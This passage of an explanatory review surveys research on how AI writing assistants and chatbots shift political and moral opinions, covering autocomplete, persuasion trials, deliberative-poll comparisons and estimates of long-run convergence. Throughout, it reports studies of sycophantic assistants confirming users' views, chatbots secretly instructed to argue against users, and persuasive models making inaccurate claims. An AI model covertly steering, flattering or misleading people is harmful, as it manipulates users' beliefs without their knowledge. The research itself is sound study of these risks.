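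With AI, writers seemed about 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100. They also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. The standard deviation of their apparent confidence, for instance, fell from 24.1 to 20.5, because AI made hesitant writers sound much surer but hardly changed those who already sounded sure.

Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about the distortions did not reliably change either figure. In another, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

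In the network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, AI edits bring societies closer by moving every message toward one position. If real edits instead exaggerate the writer's existing stance, they could push messages on opposite sides further apart. Readers might then think their opponents are more extreme than they are, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

### Reddit after ChatGPT's launch

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They placed each comment between −1 (liberal) and 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans in Congress used in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative.

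After ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, liberal users' comments scored 0.003 further left and conservative users' comments scored 0.003 further right. Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but only because most scores are very close to zero. Hostility and toxicity in the comments also fell, each by only about 1% of its average.

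ChatGPT's effect on Reddit is much harder to establish than the writing tool's effect on Change.org. ChatGPT had a single launch date, so the researchers had no comparison group like Australia, where people did not yet have the writing tool. Instead, they measured how comments changed from the three months before the launch to the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

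This removes the effect of anything that happens every winter, but not of anything specific to the winter of 2022–23. For example, if hostility fell by 3 points after the launch and had fallen by 1 point the winter before, the 2-point difference could be due to ChatGPT or to people calming down after the midterm elections on 8 November. On Change.org, the subtraction would have removed the effect of an event that affected all four countries equally, because Australian petitions would have changed too.

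Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of political slant with false launch dates, including one around the midterms, and found no similar shift. This makes a sudden effect of the elections less likely but does not rule out a gradual one. It also does not show that the fall in hostility was unrelated to the elections.

Another feature of the design could make users seem to grow more divided even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, but the last three of those months are also the "before" period for the comparison year. Someone who happened to write a lot about gun violence that autumn would count as liberal, then probably return to their usual mix of subjects over the winter. Both sides would therefore seem to move toward the centre in the comparison year, which could make users seem to move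 apart by contrast after ChatGPT's release.

No such movement would appear in the year of ChatGPT's launch, because the comments from autumn 2022 were not used in the classification. Subtracting one year's change from the other's would then make it look as if ChatGPT had driven the two sides apart. The distortion would be greatest among people who rarely comment, since a few remarks can determine which side they are assigned to. Wang and colleagues also found most of the division among these people.

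They attribute the pattern to sycophancy instead. Replies classified as AI-assisted moved toward the position of the post they answered, which would reinforce opinions when people reply to their own side. But their detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, even though nine of the sample's twelve months came before ChatGPT existed. The detector evidently mislabels a lot of human writing as AI, so its labels are weak evidence of who used ChatGPT.

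Wang and colleagues stress that they measured people's posts, not their beliefs. Röttger and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that AI makes written opinions seem more extreme, because it compares two versions by the same writer and the researchers know which one involved AI, rather than having to guess.

### Whether writers come to believe the text

To test how assistants affect writers' own opinions, researchers have given writers slanted suggestions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asking 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, a third received suggestions arguing that it is good, and a third received suggestions arguing that it is bad. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generated the suggestions as participants typed.

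People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue its position in any given sentence, though on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. On average, each assistant moved opinion towards its slant by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most participants thought their assistant's suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with it.

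Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered more divisive questions (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. Those given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

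Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though its evidence is not strictly causal. A suggestion that appears while someone is deciding what to say next draws their attention to one way of seeing the issue, which they may then develop in their own words.

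The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

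Warnings about an assistant's bias may work better when people can argue with it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversation with people who had been told it was biased toward the other party.

Both studies of slanted suggestions measured opinions soon after the writing task, so nobody knows how long the change lasts. Some participants may also have answered the survey to match what they had just written. If so, opinions people publish under their own names might last longer than those they give in an anonymous experiment, but neither study tested this.

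Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that if many people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population's position on a policy. But this would reduce disagreement only if people far from the model's position moved toward it more than those already close. They may not, since in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Averages alone don't show which group moves more, but the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could help, because it recorded each person's initial opinion.

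Ordinary writing tools also push less consistently in one direction than the experimental ones. When people argued strongly against the position assigned to GPT-3, it began to continue their argument, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert hidden instructions to keep it supporting the assigned position. GPT-4o likewise suggested Indian foods and festivals once a writer had mentioned something Indian. An assistant's default slant, meaning the way it leans when nobody has told it to persuade, may therefore matter most to people who start writing before they have decided what they think, while committed opponents are more likely to get help making the case they already believe.

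## How far conversations with assistants move opinions, and for how long

An assistant that suggests words can influence a writer who never asked for its opinion. In a conversation, it can also present evidence and answer objections. When researchers tell an AI to argue for one side, people's opinions move by as much as 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Without that instruction, opinions usually move much less, and even the largest effects mostly fade within months.

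### An AI that argues to win

Studies of overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for one side, give a rough upper limit on how far a single conversation can move opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), paid volunteers rated a British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic other than politics.

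The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the control group, the debaters moved opinion by about 8 points and AI moved it by about 14. Among people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

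Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still had an advantage over the coached debaters, except when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
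|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points smaller |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | |

The AI seems to be more persuasive because it fits in more facts, or claims that sound like them. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinion moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This weakens the hope that assistants will draw people toward expert opinion, since a fast stream of claims could just as easily draw them toward a mistake.

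Persuasion of this kind makes people more alike if it moves a policy's opponents more than its supporters. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the policy at first, but only 3.7 points among people who already leaned toward it. AI therefore seems to bring opinions closer together rather than shift everyone equally. But people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which may explain part of the difference.

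Preferences between candidates seem harder to change than views on policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. The AI was particularly effective with people who opposed the candidate, such as Trump supporters, who came to see Kamala Harris more favourably.

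### Knowing the user adds little

An assistant that remembers its users might choose better arguments for each of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of personalization in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, using experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model knew the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers had also trained it on data about people's age, gender, party and ideology. On average, personalization raised the effect by only 0.43 points, from a baseline of 8.5, and no personalization method added more than 1 point.

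These models used the information they had to argue better for a position the researchers had already chosen. The experiments therefore did not test the kind of tailoring that would matter most for convergence, in which an assistant takes one position with a conservative and another with a progressive.

How developers trained and instructed a model made a larger difference. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion 2.3 points further than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. A routine update could therefore change how strongly an assistant influences people, even if its position stays the same. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

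### What is left after a month and after ten

In the study of 707 issues, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the study that tested the debaters, 2,782 volunteers responded to a follow-up survey of their opinions in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

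Hackenburg and colleagues did not register this follow-up in advance, but they had little freedom in how to analyse it because they reused the original questions and statistical models. They also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI drew much larger donations than professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

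The effect does not seem to fade at a steady rate. If it did, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months would mean that about 83% of it remained after the first month, about twice the share the earlier study found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

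That small part could matter for someone who has many such conversations. If each one shifted their opinion by a lasting 2 points, a few could add up to a real change of mind. But the total might equally stay at 2 points, because the person has already heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects add up as a question for future research.

### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

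People are more likely to ask an assistant what happened in some event than to have it argue with them, and the answer may have a slant that neither they nor the developer intended. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment on this in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests that demanded greater representation of ethnic minorities. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others read the Wikipedia entries.

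Those who read the AI summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the two events than those who read Wikipedia. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, described it as the difference between leaning moderate and leaning somewhat liberal. Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people who now ask a chatbot about history would once have looked there. But the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right.

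Other participants read summaries that the researchers had told the AI to slant. The liberal version moved readers of every ideology in a liberal direction, which would change average opinion without necessarily making people more alike. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, so it would tend to widen the gap between them and everyone else.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers measured each model's political position, then checked whether people moved toward it after a conversation. They did when the model was instructed to argue for a side. When it only gave information, the researchers detected no movement, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter.

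Other experiments do find that opinions change when the model isn't instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted after spoken conversations with a language model. The pattern of shifts was too complicated to be explained only by the model agreeing with users. These results are compatible, because a conversation can change someone's mind without bringing them closer to the model's view. For example, two people who ask about a wealth tax may both learn that some countries have abandoned theirs. One may decide that the tax cannot work, and the other that it needs stricter rules.

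### A comparison with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for judging whether any changes assistants cause in people's opinions are for the better. It compares them with the changes seen in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question experts who disagree. They then survey the same people again. This standard is attractive because people can accept the process as fair without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

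The benchmark compares the average change in support for each proposal in past deliberative polls with the average change after other people discuss the same proposals with an assistant. Researchers check whether the two sets of changes are related. If deliberation raised support for one proposal and lowered it for another, an assistant does well when conversations with it do the same.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with 65 proposals from four American polls, six leading models and 4,088 Americans. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 political topics with an AI, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. After the political conversations, opinion tended to shift in the same directions as it had in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such relationship, so spending time with a chatbot does not by itself explain the result.

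Comparing an assistant's influence with the polls can't show whether that influence is good or bad. A match might occur because the assistant and the briefing materials share the same blind spot, and a mismatch might occur because the assistant has better information than the poll's organizers had. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out immigration and other issues on which the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Half of the topics they used were about how chatbots themselves should behave, which is not typical of political debate.

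The benchmark also cannot show whether opinion is converging, because it compares averages. Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinion separately. On a scale from 0 to 10, its standard deviation fell by about 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not clearly change after the AI conversations.

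The rise in spread is weak evidence that assistants divide people, because it was not significantly larger than the change among those who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could have caused the rise, though they did not test this. People might also have drawn different conclusions from similar answers. If opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 and everyone then moves up or down at random, typically by 0.8 points, the standard deviation rises to 3.1 without any sycophancy.

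The study also can't rule out a small pull. If Democrats and Republicans began 2 points apart, a pull of 0.05 would narrow the gap by only 0.1, which is too little for the study to detect. But the results make it unlikely that one ordinary conversation with an assistant brings people's opinions together as much as a deliberative poll does, where participants have to meet people who disagree with them.

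The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. Models differ more when they try to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. All seven outperformed standard campaign advertisements. A company's skill at building a persuasive model may therefore matter less in everyday use than in a campaign.

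### Eight weeks of covert disagreement

In all these trials, researchers chose the subject and paid people to read or talk about it, whereas in everyday life users decide what to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

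Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users argue about politics.

The trial also tests for convergence, because the chatbot argued against the policy with people who supported it and for the policy with people who opposed it. If it persuaded both groups equally well, opinions could move closer together while the average stayed the same.

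Suppose opinions follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The covert effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is then a shift of about 0.7 points. If everyone moves that far toward the other side, the standard deviation falls to about 19.5. The overt conversation's shift of about 7 points would lower it to about 15. Even the covert effect would reduce disagreement a little if it is real, but it is probably near the limit of what a trial of this size can distinguish from zero.

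The trial's result could mean that covert persuasion is powerful but rare, or that it is very weak, depending on how often the policy came up. If one participant in ten had a single exchange about it, and that exchange was as persuasive as the overt conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the trial found. If the policy came up every week for everyone, each exchange must have had almost no effect.

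The distinction matters less for predicting how two months of using such a chatbot would affect people, because the trial measured the combined effect of how often the subject arose and how well the chatbot argued. It matters more for other subjects. People may seldom mention a particular economic policy to an assistant but often ask for advice about marriages, children and ageing parents, which touches on moral questions. If covert influence is weak only because the subject rarely comes up, it could be considerably stronger in those conversations.

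Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of persuasion. Some of the covert exchanges would have taken place weeks before the final survey, so their effects had time to fade. The effect of the overt conversation would have faded less if the survey came soon after it. In the earlier study, about 40% of the effect survived for a month, which suggests that fading could account for some of the tenfold difference but not most of it.

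All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't measure the influence of an unmodified one. For example, it would not detect a default slant that moved everyone's views on immigration or divorce. The result still casts doubt on Karell's suggestion that small effects could compound in people who use chatbots frequently, because very little persuasion accumulated over eight weeks with an AI that covertly and deliberately took the opposite side.

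### When people argue back

People might listen less to an assistant once they think it favors the other political side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters claim. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation.

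Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16 to 40%). It also lowered the share of participants who completely abandoned their view from 34% to 22%.

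Participants who were warned that the AI favoured the other party wrote more and argued more. Tomaino found that many people see little point in arguing with an AI, but the warning seems to give them a reason to.

Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which messages about public policies moved the opinions of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success in reducing persuasion with a brief lesson about AI, so what people learn about AI may matter more than whether they know it wrote a message.

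A warning that cuts persuasion by 28% leaves most of the effect in place, so two groups' views could still converge even if only one group distrusts assistants. Suppose the groups average 40 and 60 on an opinion scale, the assistant is at 70, and each group would normally move 5% of the way toward it. If distrust lowers the first group's movement to 3.6% of the way, that group moves up about 1.1 points and the second moves up 0.5. The gap narrows from 20 points to about 19.4, compared with 19 without the distrust.

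Distrust could have a larger effect by keeping people away from assistants that challenge their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warned participants were less willing to use AI this way again. Participants had to finish the conversation in the experiment, but people at home can avoid an assistant's arguments by closing the window or switching to a more congenial one. The eight-week trial avoided this problem by keeping the persuasion secret, so it shows little about how people would respond to an assistant that openly disagreed with them every week.

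### Less certain, but not more alike

People can also become less sure of an opinion without giving it up. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy with GPT-4. The researchers told the model to either strengthen or weaken the view each person had expressed, while a control group talked about something other than politics. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen a view did not make people more confident.

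This counts somewhat against the prediction that flattering assistants will divide people by hardening their existing beliefs. GPT-4 did not make people more certain even when told to. But many people may already have been too certain to become much more so, and a few weeks of follow-up cannot show what years of agreement would do. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people's written opinions seem more confident, so someone could become less sure of an opinion after talking to an assistant and still publish an AI-assisted version that sounds more sure.

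Two people can both become less certain of their opinions while disagreeing as much as before, so lower confidence doesn't in itself make opinions more alike. It could make later convergence easier if people who doubt their views are more willing to change them. But it could also make them easier for other assistants, parties or friends to persuade, and these may not agree with one another.

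## How assistants differ from broadcasting, and how large their effect could be

No society has used assistants for long enough to show their lasting effect on opinion, so estimates must rely on short trials and evidence from older media. Slanted television usually moved votes by less than one percentage point in the places it reached, and broadcasting changed people's choices more readily than their moral principles. Assistants could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how much people use them for political and moral questions and how they differ from television.

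### How often politics and morals come up

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, about one in seven people in the world, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

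Only a small part of this use is political. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to label 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.3% of conversations with free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their data, and in 3.9% of those on a site for comparing models. It came up in 18.7% of conversations that people chose to publish through a link, but these are a poor guide to private use because people tend to share what they think will interest others.

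Even 3.3% overstates how often people discuss political opinions, because Zu also counts requests for help with a benefits form or an official letter as political. On the free ChatGPT services, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting, or about one in 630 of all conversations there. Across the three collections, people wanted information or an explanation in 65% of political messages, and stated an opinion or argued in only 9%.

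Zu cites OpenAI figures for July 2025 of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. If 3.9% of those were political, users worldwide sent about 700 million political messages a week, an average of one each. The estimate of 650,000 political questions a week reported by NOTUS therefore looks far too low, unless it covers something much narrower.

Moral questions are harder to count. OpenAI's researchers classified 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations as being about relationships or personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. For someone who sends 26 messages a week, that share would be about 25 messages a year. The number of moral questions is probably higher, since they also arise in requests for practical guidance. Practical guidance, information and writing together account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, according to The Living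 Library's summary of a paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues.

Few people rely on assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that in the same survey, 52% get news from television and 54% from social media and video networks. The growth is mostly in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

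American polls give higher figures. In March 2026, 46% of Americans said they used AI for news at least occasionally (Metaxa and Engler, 2026, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*). "At least occasionally" includes people who do so a few times a year.

The people who do get news from chatbots are more political than average. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news each week. If the chatbots' answers are moderate, they reach the people whose views are furthest from those answers.

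### Less exposure than television

Someone who turns on the television for a film may see the news before it, but people who use assistants mostly get politics only when they bring it up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments mostly test acceptance, because participants have to receive the message. Assistants' users choose the topic, so they should receive fewer political messages than a television channel's viewers, and the effect on their opinions should be smaller.

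But television viewers also had choices, and Fox News had less effect where cable systems carried more channels. Someone who asks a question is more attentive than someone who has left the news on. Choosing the topic also protects people less from influence when a value comes up indirectly. A man who asks how to stop arguing with his wife about housework hasn't decided to discuss gender equality, but the answer may well touch on it.

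The time people spend with assistants also suggests a smaller effect. Metaxa and Engler cite a study in which language models accounted for 2.9% of all time spent online. At that rate, someone who is online for 40 hours a week would spend about 70 minutes with them. If 3.9% of that time is political, that is less than three minutes a week, whereas Fox's regular viewers could easily watch for several hours.

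A few minutes can still matter. In Martin and Yurukoglu's study, watching Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote by about 0.3 percentage points. Also, even if the average is only three minutes, a small group of people may talk to an assistant about politics every day.

A minute of conversation might also be more persuasive than a minute of television. Nobody has compared the two directly, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Argyle (2025), however, found that interaction added little to the persuasive effect of a single generic message. Even the larger advantage would make three minutes of conversation only as persuasive as four or five minutes of reading.

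### More reach across borders and into private life

Most of the broadcasting studies concern a national network or a local station. One assistant can serve most of the world, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* gives complete estimates of some usage figures for 111 countries. This reach should raise estimates of convergence between countries, especially since Chatterji and colleagues found that use grew faster in lower-income countries. If only rich countries whose opinions were already close to the assistant's used it, the gap between them and other countries could widen.

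Assistants might also have more influence per user in places with few other sources of information. Politics came up in 5.8% of the ChatGPT conversations that Zu traced to sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 2.3% of those from North America. People may ask ChatGPT about politics more often where reliable political information is scarce or censored. But early users in poorer countries may also be unusually interested in politics, so the difference may shrink as more people start using ChatGPT.

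Assistants' wider reach is a reason to expect more convergence between countries than national television produced. It is not a reason to expect that convergence to outweigh everything that drives countries apart. Films and satellite channels also crossed borders, yet countries' values still moved apart on most questions in the World Values Survey, and assistants' answers vary by language.

Assistants can give personal advice, which seems to be the difference from broadcasting most likely to affect people's values. A Brazilian soap opera could show a woman who was happy with two children, but it couldn't advise a viewer on whether to have a third. An assistant can, and can take account of her income, her health and what her husband has said.

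People know more about their own lives than about tax policy, so they may find it easier to reject personal advice. They may also describe their situation in a way that invites the answer they want, and a sycophantic assistant will confirm what they already thought. Personal advice should still raise the estimated effect on deeper values, but no trial shows by how much.

### Tailoring, sudden changes and displacement

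A tailored answer could persuade more people by using arguments that suit them, but the gain seems to be small. Personalization added less than half a point to the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and Argyle also found little benefit from it. Tailoring reduces convergence when the assistant changes its position to suit the user. An assistant that moves halfway toward each user's view brings users' views together half as much. Overall, tailoring should lower estimates of convergence based on channels that showed everyone the same thing.

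A supplier can also change an assistant's slant much faster than a broadcaster can replace its journalists. Metaxa and Engler asked language models the same questions every week for their AI Watchman project. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, their measurements indicated that GPT-5's refusal rate for prompts about abortion rose, then returned to its earlier level a week later. They do not claim to know what caused the change.

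Sudden changes in an assistant's slant make average opinion harder to predict, but have less effect on the spread of opinion. Suppose opinion averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone moves 5% of the way toward an assistant at 70. The supplier then switches the assistant to 30, and everyone moves 5% of the way there. The average rises to 51 and returns to about 50, but the standard deviation falls to 19 and then to about 18, because both moves bring people closer together. If only one of several suppliers changes its assistant's slant, however, its users may move away from users of the other assistants.

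The effect could be larger or smaller depending on what people would have read or heard if they hadn't used an assistant. Assistants are probably replacing some web searches. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries is about a fifth of Google's, but notes that traffic data differ from that estimate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two. GIJN reports that people have also begun to use chatbots instead of search engines for some of their news.

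If an assistant mostly repeats what a search would have found, its net effect may be close to zero. Metaxa and Engler cite an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from language models as from Google. Suppose an assistant pulls its users 2% of the way toward a moderate position, and the newspaper it replaces had been pulling them 1.5% of the way, so the net pull is about 0.5%. If the assistant replaces a partisan site that had been pushing people apart, the reduction in disagreement could be larger than 2%.

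Unlike a rollout study, the eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot mostly leaves displacement out, because every participant received a chatbot.

### From eight weeks to five years

The trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is still the best starting point for an estimate, because people used the chatbot for their own purposes. The chatbot covertly argued against each user's view, which moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD).

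To turn this shift into a change in spread, suppose opinions follow a bell curve around the midpoint, everyone uses the chatbot, and everyone moves the same distance toward the other side. If we set the initial SD to 1, then:

new variance = 1 − 1.6 × shift + shift²

The 1.6 is twice the average person's distance from the midpoint, which is about 0.8 standard deviations on a bell curve. A shift of 0.034 reduces the variance from 1 to about 0.947. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it falls to 0.973, a drop of 2.7%.

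Five years contain about 32.5 eight-week periods. If each adds another 0.034 SD and nothing fades, the total shift is 1.1 SD. More than 70% of people start closer to the midpoint than that, so most would reach the middle, where the chatbot would have no side to argue against. If they stayed there, the SD would fall by about two-thirds. None of the broadcasting studies found anything like this, which is good reason to think some of the influence fades.

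When part of it fades, the shift at the end of each period is:

new shift = 0.034 + share that survives × previous shift

If half of the accumulated shift remains when the next push comes, the shift grows from 0.034 to 0.051 and then 0.060, and levels off at 0.068, where each new push only replaces what has faded.

| Share of the shift that fades every eight weeks | Shift after five years | Fall in the SD |
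|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03 SD | 3% |
| Half | 0.07 SD | 5% |
| A quarter | 0.14 SD | 10% |
| A tenth | 0.33 SD | 24% |
| None | 1.1 SD | About 65% |

If a tenth fades, the shift eventually levels off at 0.34 SD. Persistence affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. When half fades, a chatbot with twice the influence would double the shift, to 0.14 SD. If only half the population used it, the average shift would be half as large. Continuing for fifty years instead of five would change almost nothing. But the shift would be about five times as large if a tenth faded instead of half, and sixteen times as large if none did.

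The evidence on how long effects last is too imprecise to choose between the middle rows. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so more than half seems to fade within eight weeks. But in the longer follow-up, 15% remained after about ten months (1.9 of 12.9 points). If 15% of each push lasts the full five years and the rest disappears before the next one, the shift reaches about 0.2 SD and the SD falls by 15%.

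The plausible range for the ten-month effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26% of the original effect. Using those percentages instead gives a shift of 0.07 to 0.31 SD, almost the same range as assuming that either half or a tenth of the effect fades. The uncertainty in one follow-up survey is therefore enough to make the estimated shift either small or large.

All these figures assume that arguments still persuade people who hear them again, and that people keep using the assistant without noticing that it always disagrees with them.

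The most important assumption is that the assistant has been instructed to argue against its users' views. Ordinary assistants don't have that instruction, and trials without it have found no clear sign of convergence. The table is therefore closer to an estimate of what a company could do if it secretly tried to reduce disagreement than to a forecast for today's products.

### What television would predict

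The effects of television fall in a similar range, though the comparison is rough. Where slanted television became available, votes typically shifted by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. If the population is evenly split and opinions follow a bell curve, that is about 0.01 to 0.03 SD, slightly less than the covert chatbot's effect. But everyone in the trial had the chatbot, whereas most people who could get Fox did not watch it.

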